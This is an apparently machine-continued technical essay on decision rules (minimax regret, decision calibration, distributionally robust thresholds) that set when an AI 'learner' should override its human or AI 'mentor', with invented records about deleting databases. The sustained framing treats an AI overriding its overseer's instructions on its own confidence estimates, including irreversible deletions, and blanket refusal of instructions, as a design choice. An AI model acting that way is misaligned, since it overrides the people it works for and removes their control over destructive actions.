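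The rule is this lenient because it gives full weight to the top of the interval. After 14 flawless cases, the interval runs from about 0.81 to 1. Deferring could lose 1.00 unit more than overriding if the mentor is always wrong in such cases, and overriding could lose 0.93 more than deferring if the true value is at the lower limit. The learner overrides because 1.00 is slightly larger than 0.93, even though 14 cases are weak evidence that the mentor is always wrong.

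### When the band reaches 1

Suppose the designer knows that the maximum calibration error is at most α. The band then runs from v − α to v + α, but it has to stop at 1. For reports above 1 − α, the interval is v − α to 1, and its midpoint is (1 + v − α)/2. This exceeds t* when

v > 2t* − (1 − α).

Shortening the band at the top pulls its midpoint below the report, so the learner needs a higher report to override. If t* is at least 1 − α/2, the learner doesn't override even when its report is 1.

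Rothblum and Yona prove the same formula for a single threshold, chosen in advance and used for all reports. They choose the threshold that minimises the largest regret over every predictor with a maximum calibration error of at most α and every population it might be applied to. They measure regret against the best fixed threshold in hindsight.

| Baseline threshold t* | Threshold that minimises the largest regret |
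|---|---|
| Up to α/2 | 0 (always overrides) |
| α/2 to α | 2t* − α |
| α to 1 − α | t* |
| 1 − α to 1 − α/2 | 2t* − (1 − α) |
| Above 1 − α/2 | 1 (never overrides) |

With α = 0.05, the threshold stays at 0.90 when t* is 0.90 and rises to 0.97 when t* is 0.96. The learner never overrides its mentor when t* is 0.99.

The benefit is largest at extreme values of t*. When t* is 0.99, a learner that keeps the baseline threshold can lose five units per case, as in the earlier example. A learner that never overrides can lose at most one unit per case, if the mentor is always wrong. When t* is 0.9, the largest possible loss is 0.5 units, and no other fixed threshold reduces it.

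When t* is high, several thresholds minimise the largest regret. If t* is 0.96, every threshold from 0.97 to 1 has a largest regret of one unit, because the worst case for each is a wrong deferral. The midpoint rule gives a reason to choose 0.97. At a report of 0.98, the interval is 0.93 to 1, so overriding could lose 0.75 units and deferring could lose one. A learner with a threshold of 0.99 would defer at that report and risk the larger loss.

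When t* is close to 0, the rule makes the learner more willing to override. In the reversed example from the previous section, the mentor advises deleting a database that has no backup, and t* is 0.01. With α = 0.05, the learner always keeps the database, because even a report of 0 gives an interval from 0 to 0.05, whose midpoint is 0.025. Under the unanimity rule, with deferring as the default, the learner deleted it. A learner that follows minimax regret avoids the more harmful mistake, whether that comes from overriding or from deferring. But it would also refuse every instruction to delete a database without a backup, however good the mentor's reasons, until someone had shown that its maximum calibration error was below 0.02.

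### Bounding the average error

The maximum calibration error is hard to measure, because it may occur at a report that the learner seldom gives. Rothblum and Yona therefore also solve the problem for a bound α on the expected calibration error. The threshold again stays at t* between α and 1 − α. Above 1 − α, it becomes

αt*/(1 − t*)

or 1, whichever is smaller. Below α, the corresponding formula is 1 + α − α/t*, which falls almost immediately to the bottom of the scale.

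The upper formula balances two bad cases. In the first, all the error falls on the cases where the learner overrides. With a threshold of j, this is worst when the learner reports about j in a share α/j of cases, the mentor is right in all of them, and the learner is perfectly calibrated everywhere else. The average error is then α, and the average regret is (L + G)αt*/j. In the second, the mentor is always wrong and the learner always reports slightly less than j, so it defers every time and its regret is (L + G)(1 − t*). Setting the two regrets equal gives j = αt*/(1 − t*).

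This version is more conservative for the same α, because a limit on the average allows a few very large errors. Take t* = 0.96, so that G is 1 and L is 24, and α = 0.05. Under the limit on the average, a learner could report 1 in 5% of cases even if the mentor is right in all of them. Each of those overrides loses 24 units, or 1.2 units on average over all cases, whereas a learner that never overrides loses at most 1 unit. A maximum error of 0.05 rules this out, because the mentor must be wrong at least 95% of the time when the learner reports 1.

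| Baseline threshold t* | Maximum error at most 0.05 | Expected error at most 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.951 | 0.952 | 0.970 |
| 0.96 | 0.97 | Never overrides |
| 0.99 | Never overrides | Never overrides |

Under the expected-error version, the learner never overrides once t* reaches 1/(1 + α), the same limit as for the maxmin rule. Overriding at t* = 0.99 would therefore require an expected calibration error below about 0.01. The best model in the LifeEval tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an error of 0.025.

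In practice, the expected-error version can be less cautious, because a learner's average error is usually much smaller than its largest. In the invented record, the maximum error is 0.13 and the expected error is 0.016. With a backup, the maximum-error formula raises the threshold from 0.90 to 0.93. At a report of 0.93, the interval runs from 0.80 to 1 and its midpoint is 0.90, so the learner is indifferent. The expected-error formula leaves the threshold at 0.90, so the learner continues to delete databases it should keep.

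The formula doesn't account for the problem because it assumes nothing about how often the learner gives each report. It allows for the case where every report is slightly above 0.90 but below the true frequency, and there a higher threshold would be a serious mistake. But the designer can see that the learner reports 0.93 in only 4% of cases. If the whole expected error of 0.016 came from those cases, the true frequency there could be as low as 0.53. The midpoint of the interval from 0.53 to 1 is about 0.76, so the learner correctly defers. Rothblum and Yona suggest using this kind of information in future work. It is easy to collect, because the designer can count reports without knowing whether the mentor was right.

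### Why the worst predictor is so simple

Finding the largest regret means searching through every predictor and every population that satisfy the bound. The proof makes this search manageable by showing that the worst case always has a simple form.

The learner's threshold and any other threshold lead to different actions only for reports between them, so only those reports affect the regret. The regret is the sum of the average losses at those reports, each multiplied by the report's share of cases.

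When the bound is on the maximum calibration error, the worst predictor can be one that always gives the same probability. Any predictor can be replaced by one that always gives the report with the largest average loss among those between the thresholds. The regret can't fall, because an average is never larger than the largest value in it. The new predictor also satisfies the bound, since the error at that report hasn't changed.

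This step fails for the expected calibration error. The report with the largest loss may also have a large error, and giving it in every case could push the average error above α. Instead, the proof replaces all the reports between the thresholds with their average, and does the same with their true frequencies. Overstatements and understatements partly cancel, so the average error can't rise, and the regret stays the same because it depends only on the total. The other cases form a second group, in which the predictor is exactly right. The worst predictor then needs at most two values, as in the earlier example of a learner that is completely wrong in 5% of cases and perfectly calibrated in the rest.

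A small calculation with a few unknowns then gives the formulas above. The argument also shows that the worst case is artificial, since it involves a predictor that gives the same probability for every input, which no real network does. Because the guarantee covers such predictors, it is stricter or looser than a particular network needs.

### Tests on head-injury patients

Rothblum and Yona tested the formulas on the traumatic brain injury trials mentioned earlier. Their model, a logistic regression, predicted the risk of death by six months from a weighted sum of the patient's characteristics. Treating a patient corresponds to overriding. They measured the average payoff with the smaller of L and G set to 1.

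The first experiment compared the two formulas over 100 random splits of the data into training and test patients. Each formula used the model's true calibration error on the test patients, which a designer wouldn't normally know. The expected-error version improved slightly on the baseline threshold, but the maximum-error version often made decisions worse.

The maximum error came from the few patients with a high predicted risk, but the formula uses the same α for low-risk patients, for whom the predictions were useful. For example, if the maximum error were 0.3, the formula would mean treating every patient whenever t* was below 0.15, although the model was helpful for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.4. A designer could avoid this by using a separate bound for each range of reports, as with the asymmetric bands discussed earlier.

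The second experiment varied the share of patients used for training from 20% to 80% and set α to 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2. The results are averages over values of t* spread evenly from 0 to 1. The expected-error formula improved decisions when there was little training data. With more data, the model was better calibrated and a high α was much less useful. The formula changes the threshold only when t* is within α of 0 or 1, which is 10% of the range at α = 0.05 and 40% at α = 0.2, so an unnecessarily high α affects many more decisions.

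The third experiment concerned patients who had hypoxia, a lack of oxygen, before or at admission. Rothblum and Yona trained a model on all patients, without hypoxia status as an input, then tested it separately on those with and without hypoxia. Its calibration was much worse for patients with hypoxia. At some thresholds, using the model was worse than ignoring it and giving everyone the same treatment. The expected-error formula with α = 0.2 removed nearly all of this harm.

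It did so mostly by ignoring the model. With α = 0.2, the formula recommends treating everyone when t* is below about 0.17 and nobody when it is above about 0.83, and it changes nothing between 0.2 and 0.8. For a learner with a high t*, the equivalent is to stop overriding. That may well be the right response to an unreliable model, but it doesn't help the learner find the cases where it should override. The experiment is also only a partial test of distribution shift, because the training data included patients with hypoxia. In the 2023 published version, Rothblum and Yona present the work mainly as a question of fairness to subgroups.

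All these results come from one dataset and one simple model. They show that the formula can help when calibration is poor, but not how well it would work for a neural network that disagrees with a mentor.

### Later work on thresholds and α

No one appears to have published a later test of the formula on neural networks. Perez-Lebel and colleagues cite the formula, but they used their experiments on language tasks to study when recalibration is enough and when a model needs further training.

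The closest later study is *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, in which Dominitz and Manski (2025) choose a prediction model and a threshold together to minimise the largest regret. They measure regret against a decision-maker who knows the true probability for every kind of case, a more demanding benchmark than Rothblum and Yona's. Their examples have four kinds of case and five prediction models, only one of which is flexible enough to represent any pattern of probabilities.

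If the true probability could vary in any way from one kind of case to the next, the four simple models had a large largest regret even with unlimited data. If it could only rise or stay the same, their largest regret was often close to zero, provided the threshold suited the model, and the best threshold was not always t*. For a learner, the equivalent would be knowing that the mentor's chance of being wrong never falls as a database sits idle for longer. Such knowledge can reduce the largest regret far more than a new threshold alone, because it rules out many ways the model could be wrong. Dominitz and Manski derived these results by algebra and computation and did not test them on patients or learners.

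A designer still has to choose α. Rothblum and Yona say it should reflect the miscalibration the designer expects in use, which the designer can't estimate from past data if the cases change. Lowering the model's calibration error is not always practical. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) points out that the data needed for full calibration can grow exponentially with the dimension of the outcome, which is one reason to study weaker guarantees.

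*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) describes a decision system based on a language model that counts errors instead of choosing α. The system estimates the risk that each of its answers is wrong, and abstains if the risk is above a limit. To set the limit, the researchers test candidates from strict to permissive, and stop at the first one for which they can't show, with 90% confidence, that the error rate is below a target. They do this on ordinary data and on data that imitate a shift. For unfamiliar inputs, the system uses the stricter of the two resulting limits, so detecting a shift can only make it more cautious. This guarantee applies only to data like those in the tests, and a new kind of shift could cause more errors.

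### Objections to minimax regret

A learner that uses the midpoint rule often ignores how doubtful its probability is. At a t* of 0.9, it overrides on a report of 0.93 whether the band extends 0.01 or 0.07 on each side. An ambiguity-averse designer wants that doubt to affect the decision. The rule also can't explain why people prefer the urn with known proportions in Ellsberg's example. In the earlier $100 bets, a bet on red has a largest regret of $10 with either urn, so the rule ranks them equally.

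The defence is that a symmetric band contains no information about which mistake the learner is making, so widening it raises the largest regret of both options by the same amount. A designer who thinks overconfidence is more likely than underconfidence should lower the bottom of the band, which makes the rule more cautious. This is a good answer when the designer knows something about the direction of the error. If they only want more caution when the evidence is thin, minimax regret won't provide it until the band reaches 1.

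Minimising the largest regret can also mean splitting the decision. *Coping with Inductive Risk* gives a formula for the share of people who should receive each treatment when a planner can treat similar people differently. By this formula, with an interval from 0.88 to 0.98, the learner should delete 80% of such databases and keep the rest. The largest regret is then 0.16 units per database, compared with 0.20 if the learner deletes them all. Splitting limits the damage from either mistake, and it is reasonable for a hundred similar databases. For a single database it means choosing at random, which is no more acceptable here than under the maxmin rule. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) treats the increase in regret, here only 0.04 units, as the loss from requiring an all-or-nothing choice.

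A more serious objection is that the learner's choice between two options can depend on a third that it rejects. Suppose the learner can also upgrade the database, which gains 9 units if the database is useful and loses 1.5 if it is useless. The next table uses the same interval, from 0.88 to 0.98.

| Option | Expected payoff at 0.88 | Expected payoff at 0.98 | Largest regret without the upgrade option | Largest regret with it |
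|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defer (keep) | −0.88 | −0.98 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Override (delete) | −1.08 | −0.18 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| Upgrade | −0.24 | −1.29 | Not available | 1.11 |

If the learner can only keep or delete the database, it deletes it. If it can also upgrade the database, it keeps it as it is, even though the payoffs from keeping and deleting haven't changed. The learner doesn't choose the upgrade, which has the largest regret of the three. But upgrading would have been the best option at 0.88, so making it available increases the regret from deleting. Expected utility and the maxmin rule avoid this problem because they value each option independently of the others.

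Manski's argument for minimax regret is a partial reply. He values the rule because maximum regret measures how much a lack of knowledge worsens a decision. An option with a small maximum regret is close to the best available under every probability in the set, and which option is best depends on which are available. On this view, the upgrade matters even though the learner rejects it, because it shows that deleting the database could mean giving up more than the learner had thought.

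That explains why regret should change when the list of options changes, but it is less convincing as a reason to reverse the choice between keeping and deleting. The learner still can't get the benefit of the upgrade by keeping the database as it is. The reply works best when the only options are to override or defer, because no third option can then affect the choice. A real learner can usually also archive, postpone or ask for help, so its designer would have to fix the list in advance and include only actions that someone would actually take. Otherwise, anyone who can add an option, including the learner itself, could reverse the decision without learning anything new about the database.

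## Acting on forecasts that are only partly calibrated

An error band limits how wrong each probability can be, but it allows all the errors to be in the same direction. With a band of 0.05, the true probability could be 0.88 every time the learner reports 0.93, and the maxmin and unanimity rules guard against that. A designer often knows more than the band, such as how the errors balance out. For example, if the learner's reports above 0.9 are right on average, some can be too high only if others are too low.

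In *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues work out how to use partial knowledge of a forecast's errors. Their cautious decision-maker maximizes its expected payoff in the worst case consistent with that knowledge. They find that even this decision-maker should sometimes take the forecasts at face value.

### Calibration against a list of tests

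Let v be the reported probability that the mentor is wrong, and let y be 1 if the mentor turns out to be wrong and 0 if it turns out to be right. A test gives each report a weight h(v), and the learner passes if its weighted errors average zero:

average of h(v) × (y − v) = 0.

If every report has a weight of 1, the test checks only for overall bias. If reports between 0.6 and 0.7 have a weight of 1 and all others have 0, it checks for bias only in that range. A learner that passes every possible test is fully calibrated.

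In the invented record of 1,000 cases, the learner's reports add up to 313.2 expected mentor errors, and the mentor made 311. The learner therefore almost passes the test for overall bias. It fails a test of the 0.93 reports alone, which add up to 37.2 expected errors when there were 32.

Let q(v) be the true frequency of mentor error when the learner reports v. Each test the learner passes rules out some functions q. The functions that remain form a set Q, which is like a credal set covering all the reports at once. The robust rule is the policy with the highest worst-case average payoff over the functions in Q.

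If the learner passes every test, Q contains only q(v) = v, and the learner should override whenever v exceeds t*. If nobody has tested it, Q contains every possible function, so the reports carry no information and the learner should take the same action in every case. In the running case with a backup, that action is to defer, because the worst payoff is −1 for deferring and −9 for overriding.

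### The worst frequencies the tests allow

Between these extremes, the solution has a simple form. Let V(p) be the best payoff available when the mentor is wrong with probability p:

V(p) = max{−Gp, −L(1 − p)}.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that, for tests h₁ to hₖ, there are fixed numbers λ₁ to λₖ such that the worst-case frequency at report v is a value of p that minimises

V(p) + p × (λ₁h₁(v) + … + λₖhₖ(v)).

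The robust rule picks the best action for this p instead of for v, as if an opponent had shifted the forecast in the most harmful way the tests allow. Without tests, the opponent would set p to t* at every report, because V is lowest there. The λ terms act as penalties that keep the shifted frequencies consistent with the tests.

The result can be strange when the list of tests is short. A network with a linear final layer, trained to minimise squared error, passes the test h(v) = v once training converges. Suppose the learner is known to pass only this test and gives each report as often as in the invented record. With a backup, λ is 2 and the tilted frequencies are as follows.

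| Report | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case frequency | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |

The test gives more weight to high reports, so a few large errors there can offset opposite errors at many low reports. In this worst case, the mentor is never wrong when the learner reports 0.93, so the learner defers.

At reports of 0.10 and 0.30, the tilted frequency equals the threshold, so overriding and deferring look equally good. Preciado (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control*, points out that breaking such ties arbitrarily can give a rule that isn't worst-case optimal, and that the optimal rule may have to choose at random. Here the optimal rule overrides in 8% of cases at 0.10, in 4% at 0.30, and never at higher reports. No sensible designer would use this rule, because it overrides only when the learner thinks the mentor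 is probably right. If the designer forbids random choices, the learner always defers.

Sorting the reports into bins and correcting the average in each gives a more useful list of tests, one per bin. The robust rule then replaces each report with the average report in its bin. For example, if the threshold is 0.9 and a bin running from 0.85 to 0.95 has an average report of 0.89, the learner should defer throughout the bin, even at 0.94. But if the designer puts a bin boundary at 0.9, each bin's average is on the same side of the threshold as all its reports, so the learner can act on its reports without adjusting them.

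### Decision calibration

Two bins are enough if the boundary between them is at the threshold for overriding. A forecaster has *decision calibration* if its errors average zero within each group of forecasts that recommend the same action. The learner can therefore test the average error separately on the cases where it would override and the cases where it would defer.

Zhao, Kim and colleagues introduced decision calibration in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) because full calibration needs too much data when there are many possible outcomes. They wanted forecasts that would serve every decision-maker with a limited number of actions. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that meeting this goal is computationally inefficient even with two actions. A learner with one known table of payoffs has an easier task because it needs only one test per action.

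The central theorem of Kiyani and colleagues is that a learner that passes these tests should act on its reports unadjusted, because no other rule based on the reports has a better worst case. The expected payoff of each action is linear in the probability of mentor error, so the average payoff from overriding depends only on how often the mentor is wrong in the override group. The override test fixes that frequency, and the other test fixes the frequency in the defer group. The unadjusted rule therefore has the same average payoff under every q in Q. Q includes the case where all the reports are correct, and no other rule can do better in that case, so no other rule can have a better worst case.

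Passing further tests doesn't change this conclusion. They make Q smaller, but they never exclude the possibility that the reports are correct.

The next record, also invented, passes both tests although every report is wrong. The database has a backup, so the threshold is 0.9.

| Report | Cases | Mentor errors implied | Actual mentor errors | True frequency | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 750 | 150 | 135 | 0.18 | Defer |
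| 0.80 | 100 | 80 | 95 | 0.95 | Defer |
| 0.92 | 100 | 92 | 98 | 0.98 | Override |
| 0.98 | 50 | 49 | 43 | 0.86 | Override |

The learner's reports imply 230 mentor errors in the cases where it defers and 141 in the cases where it overrides, and both counts match the actual errors. The learner loses 230 units by deferring and 81 by overriding (nine wrong deletions at nine units each). The total loss of 311 units equals the loss expected from its reports.

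The largest error is 0.15. A maxmin learner with an error band that wide would never override and would lose 371 units. Rothblum and Yona's threshold for a maximum error of 0.15 is 0.95. A learner using it would override only at 0.98, the one group where overriding is a mistake, and would lose 391 units. Both rules guard against all the high reports being too high, a possibility the override test has ruled out.

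Someone who knew the true frequencies would override at 0.80, defer at 0.98 and lose only 241 units. But a designer who knew only the two test results couldn't tell this record from one in which the reports are correct. If the reports were correct, deferring at 0.98 would lose 40 units more than overriding. A designer who has the whole table should use it to correct the reports. The theorem is for designers who know nothing about the errors except the test results.

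Its practical advantage is that the tests pool many cases. A network may never output a forecast of 0.9314 twice, but a designer can still check its overrides as one group. But pooling doesn't reduce the number of overrides needed to certify a high threshold.

### What the tests have to cover

Preciado shows that the worst-case result needs only one test, not two, if that test weights each error by its effect on the payoff of the chosen action. For the learner, the weight is L when it overrides and −G when it defers. But errors in the two groups can then cancel. The learner could report 0.93 for each of 40 overrides and be right in only 32, losing 46.8 units more than its reports predict. It would still pass if its deferrals lost 46.8 units less than predicted, even though it would have done better never to override. Separate tests prevent this, because a learner that passes the override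 test is right in more than 90% of its overrides.

The theorem also assumes the same payoffs in every case. Suppose the learner reports 0.995 for 1,000 databases, of which 800 have a backup and 200 don't. The reports imply that the mentor is right about five of them, and it is, so the override test passes. But all five are among the 200 without a backup. Deleting those 200 loses 5 × 99 = 495 units, while keeping them loses 195. Preciado gives a similar example for automatic controllers, where an average error of zero hides a bias because the same error matters more in some situations than in others. The designer should test overrides separately for databases with and without a backup.

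Real tests also never average exactly zero. Let ε be the largest average error in either test, counted over all cases. Kiyani and colleagues prove that the unadjusted rule's worst-case payoff is within mKε of the best possible, where m is the number of actions and K is the steepest rate at which any payoff changes with the probability. In the original invented record, ε is 0.0052 because there were 5.2 too few mentor errors among the overrides in 1,000 cases. With a backup, K is 9 and the bound is 0.094 units per case. Without one, K is 99 and the same ε gives a bound of 1.03 units, which is more than the learner could lose by always deferring. So when actions are irreversible, a learner that nearly passes the tests may still have no useful guarantee.

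### If the mentor also gives a probability

A mentor may state its confidence along with its advice. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) applies the same worst-case approach to a decision-maker who sees several calibrated forecasts, and shows that the forecasts together can reveal more than any one of them.

In their example, two people forecast rain over a period divided into thirds.

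| | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Forecaster 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| True frequency of rain | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

Forecaster 2 is calibrated, so it rains on two thirds of the days in the first third. Forecaster 1 gives 1/3 for the first and middle thirds together, which can be right only if it never rains in the middle third. Someone who prepares for rain when its probability is above one half can now prepare on the right days, which they couldn't do with either forecast alone.

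A learner could combine its own probability with the mentor's in the same way to find cases for overriding the mentor that it could not identify from either forecast alone. Both forecasts have to be calibrated, and even then they usually narrow down the true frequencies without fully determining them.

### Two experiments

Kiyani and colleagues tested their robust rule on two public datasets. In one, a small neural network predicted daily demand for shared bicycles, and the decision-maker chose among three staffing levels. In the other, it predicted California house values, and the decision-maker chose among three levels of investment. For the robust rule, they assumed only that the forecasts pass the test that squared-error training provides, h(v) = v. They compared it with the unadjusted rule on ordinary test data and on outcomes altered to be as harmful as that assumption allows, either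 to the robust rule or to the unadjusted one.

| Average payoff | Bicycles, unadjusted | Bicycles, robust | Housing, unadjusted | Housing, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 0.474 | 0.463 | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Worst case for the robust rule | 0.402 | 0.410 | 0.160 | 0.164 |
| Worst case for the unadjusted rule | 0.393 | 0.412 | 0.155 | 0.166 |

The pattern fits the theory, but the differences are small and reported without margins of error. Robustness lowers the payoff by 2% to 4% on ordinary data and raises it by 5% to 7% in the case that is worst for the unadjusted rule. If these were the only two cases, the robust rule would be better on average only if the worst case had a probability above about 37% for bicycles or 45% for housing, and few designers would expect it that often.

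The payoffs probably helped keep the differences small. Neither problem includes a mistake nearly as serious as deleting a needed database with no backup. In the housing problem, the highest level of investment is never the best choice, so the decision-maker effectively has only two options. Even at the highest possible house value, its payoff is 0.61, compared with 0.625 for the middle level.

These experiments don't test the theorem about decision calibration, which gives the conditions under which the robust rule is unnecessary. The harmful outcomes were also artificial, so the experiments show how the rule behaves when its assumptions hold but don't measure how often a real change would be that harmful.

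### A guarantee about averages

Decision calibration protects the total payoff over many cases, and gains in some cases can offset losses in others. In the record that passes both tests, the overrides at 0.92 gain 80 units compared with deferring, and those at 0.98 lose 20. If each database belongs to a different company, the companies in the 0.98 group don't benefit from the gains in the 0.92 group. For the 0.98 group, the learner forecasts a 2% chance that a company needs the database about to be deleted, when the real chance is 14%.

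This is a poor guarantee for someone with a single irreplaceable database. A learner might pass the tests despite being badly wrong about that kind of database, as long as it errs the other way elsewhere. A designer can test each important kind of case separately, but rare kinds have few records. Kiyani and colleagues also exclude decision-makers who dislike variation in the outcome itself, such as a company that would accept a lower average payoff to avoid an occasional very bad year.

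Passing both tests doesn't guarantee that a learner is useful either, since one that always reports the mentor's overall error rate passes them. Preciado proves more generally that passing such tests doesn't limit how much worse a decision-maker does than someone who knows the true probabilities.

### When the mix of cases changes

Calibration often fails under distribution shift, and decision calibration can fail even if the mentor's error rate at each forecast stays the same. Suppose the learner used to report 0.92 in 100 cases and 0.98 in 50, then moves to a company where it reports 0.92 in 50 cases and 0.98 in 150. The mentor is still wrong 98% of the time at 0.92 and 86% of the time at 0.98. The learner overrides in all 200 cases and its forecasts imply 193 mentor errors, but the mentor makes only 178, or 89%. Overriding loses 198 units, while deferring would have lost 178.

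Preciado shows that such a change can widen the gap between the predicted and actual average payoff by at most the range of possible payoff errors in a single case, multiplied by the *total variation distance* between the old and new cases. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one set of cases. In the running case, the range is about 10 units with a backup and 100 without, so a distance of 0.01 can add about 0.1 units per case to the gap with a backup and about 1 unit without one.

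If only the mix of requests changes, a designer who knows the new mix can reweight the old records to match it. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tried this with systems that answer only when they are confident enough. When the share of requests outside the system's scope rose to 30%, the accuracy of its answers fell to 75.3%. Exact reweighting brought accuracy back to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

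Reweighting can't help when the inputs look the same but the outcomes change, as when a company starts to need databases it used to leave idle. The designer then needs data on new outcomes. In the same study, recalibrating on these data restored accuracy after a 5% change only by roughly halving the number of answers the system gave. After a 10% change, the recalibrated system stopped answering. Monitoring detected a 2.5% change within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time, so a learner in that position would usually keep overriding its mentor based on tests it no longer passes.

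## Distributionally robust thresholds

When a learner can't detect a change in its cases quickly, its designer can prepare for one in advance. *Distributionally robust optimisation* starts from an estimated distribution, allows for every distribution within a stated distance of it, and chooses the action that does best under the worst of them. The allowed distributions form a *ball*, and the stated distance is its *radius*. In the survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, the decision-maker picks the action x that minimises

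max over P in the ball of (expected loss of x under P).

This is maxmin expected utility with a particular kind of credal set.

Kuhn and colleagues trace the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Distributions with the same mean and variance can be very different, so the set of all of them always includes some that the data make implausible. Later researchers instead used balls around a reference distribution, which they could shrink as they collected more data.

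### Training a model and choosing an action

In machine learning, the ball usually surrounds the training data, and the optimisation is over the network's weights. This produces a network whose average loss would stay low even if the data were somewhat different. A learner deciding about one database already has a trained network and a probability of 0.93, so its ball surrounds that probability, and the optimisation is over two actions, deferring and overriding.

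Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, ask whether the recommended action would change if the model were slightly wrong. They assume that the modellers have done their best with the time and computing power they had. In their example, a statistician fits a normal distribution to data that come from an exponential one. With enough data, the estimated mean is still good, but the estimated probability of landing in a given interval may be far off, so how much the error matters depends on which of these the decision uses.

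The second step is still necessary after robust training, because a robustly trained network can still output 0.9999 on an input it gets wrong. The training may also not have been designed to handle a shift. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, point out that most guarantees for robust training require the radius to shrink to zero as the data grow. That protects against overfitting a small sample, but it doesn't help when the data come from the wrong company, however large the sample.

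### Four balls and their thresholds

If the learner measures payoffs relative to deferring, deferring has a fixed payoff of 0. So, as under the unanimity rule, the learner overrides only if the lowest probability of mentor error in the ball exceeds t*. For any ball, the threshold is therefore the report whose ball has t* as its lowest probability. *Robust Forecasting* (2020) similarly proves that, for yes-or-no forecasts in general, the robust choice depends only on the lowest and highest probabilities in the set.

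As with the choice of a default, the designer should give the fixed payoff to the less harmful action, because the rule always favours the action with the fixed payoff more as doubt grows. Monetary policy presents a similar problem. According to *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026), doubt about the model made the recommended policy gentler in one tradition and more forceful in another, depending on how economists modelled the doubt.

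With only two outcomes, the total variation distance between two distributions is the absolute difference between their probabilities of mentor error. A ball of radius ε is therefore the familiar error band, and the threshold is t* + ε.

*Contamination*, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964, assumes that a share ε of cases comes from some other, unknown source. The true probability is then (1 − ε)v + εq, where q is the probability of mentor error in the strange cases. In the worst case q is 0 and the threshold is

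t*/(1 − ε).

With ε = 0.05 and t* = 0.9, the threshold is 0.947. Statisticians often restrict q to keep the set from becoming too large. If the designer is sure that the mentor is wrong in at least half of the strange cases, the threshold falls to (0.9 − 0.025)/0.95 = 0.921, so a learner that reports 0.93 can override the mentor.

The *chi-squared* distance divides the squared difference by the variance of the outcome, so that the ball contains every p with

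(p − v)²/(v(1 − v)) ≤ ρ.

It reaches down to v − √(ρv(1 − v)). Setting this equal to t* and solving for v gives the threshold

(2t* + ρ + √(ρ² + 4ρt*(1 − t*))) / (2(1 + ρ)).

The *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, also called relative entropy, measures how strongly data from p would count against v. The ball contains every p with

p ln(p/v) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − v)) ≤ C.

The threshold is the value of v above t* at which the left-hand side equals C when p = t*. It has no simple formula but is easy to compute numerically. For small differences, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is about half the chi-squared distance, so ρ = 0.04 is comparable to C = 0.02.

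| Ball | t* = 0.5 | t* = 0.9 | t* = 0.96 | t* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation, 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.95 | Never overrides | Never overrides |
| Contamination, 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.947 | Never overrides | Never overrides |
| Chi-squared, 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.945 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| Kullback-Leibler, 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.949 | 0.988 | 0.9995 |

At t* = 0.9, the choice of distance hardly matters, since all four thresholds are within half a percentage point of 0.947. At t* = 0.99, the case where the database has no backup, the choice of distance determines whether the learner can ever delete anything.

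### Balls that shrink as confidence grows

The chi-squared and Kullback-Leibler balls shrink as the report approaches 1. With C = 0.02, the ball around 0.93 reaches down to about 0.874, more than five percentage points below the report. The ball around 0.9995 reaches down only to about 0.990, and the ball around 1 contains only 1. A learner that reports 0.9999 may therefore delete a database with no backup, which a fixed band of 0.05 would never allow.

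This is dangerous if the confidence itself is miscalibrated. In the discussion of temperature scaling, a temperature of 1.87 corrected an overconfident network's report of 0.93 to 0.80. If the same correction holds for higher reports, a report of 0.9995 should be 0.983. The Kullback-Leibler rule lets the learner override at that report, and each such deletion loses about 0.7 units more on average than deferring would. A more overconfident network would have given a higher report, making the ball even smaller.

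Measured errors can be much larger than this. The model that Finlay and colleagues trained with rewards only for correct maths answers had an average confidence of about 0.99 on SimpleQA but was right 5% of the time. A Kullback-Leibler ball around 0.993 would need a radius of about 4.5 to include 0.05, which is more than 200 times the radius used here.

The shrinking comes from how these distances treat outcomes to which the estimate gives zero probability. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) notes that a ball of this kind excludes every distribution that gives such an outcome any probability. Similarly, the review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) explains that distributions in a Kullback-Leibler ball can drop scenarios from the estimate but can't add new ones, while those in a total variation ball can do both.

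Swapping the two distributions in the Kullback-Leibler formula removes part of the problem. The ball then contains every p with v ln(v/p) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − p)) ≤ C. At a report of 1 and C = 0.02, the lowest p in the ball is e^(−0.02), or 0.980, so a learner with a t* of 0.99 never overrides. At t* = 0.9 its threshold is 0.954, close to the others. This version also agrees with counting held-out cases. If n test overrides were all correct and C is ln 20/n, the lowest p in the ball around the observed frequency of 1 is the 95% lower limit. The learner then needs 29 cases to pass 0.9 and 299 to pass 0.99.

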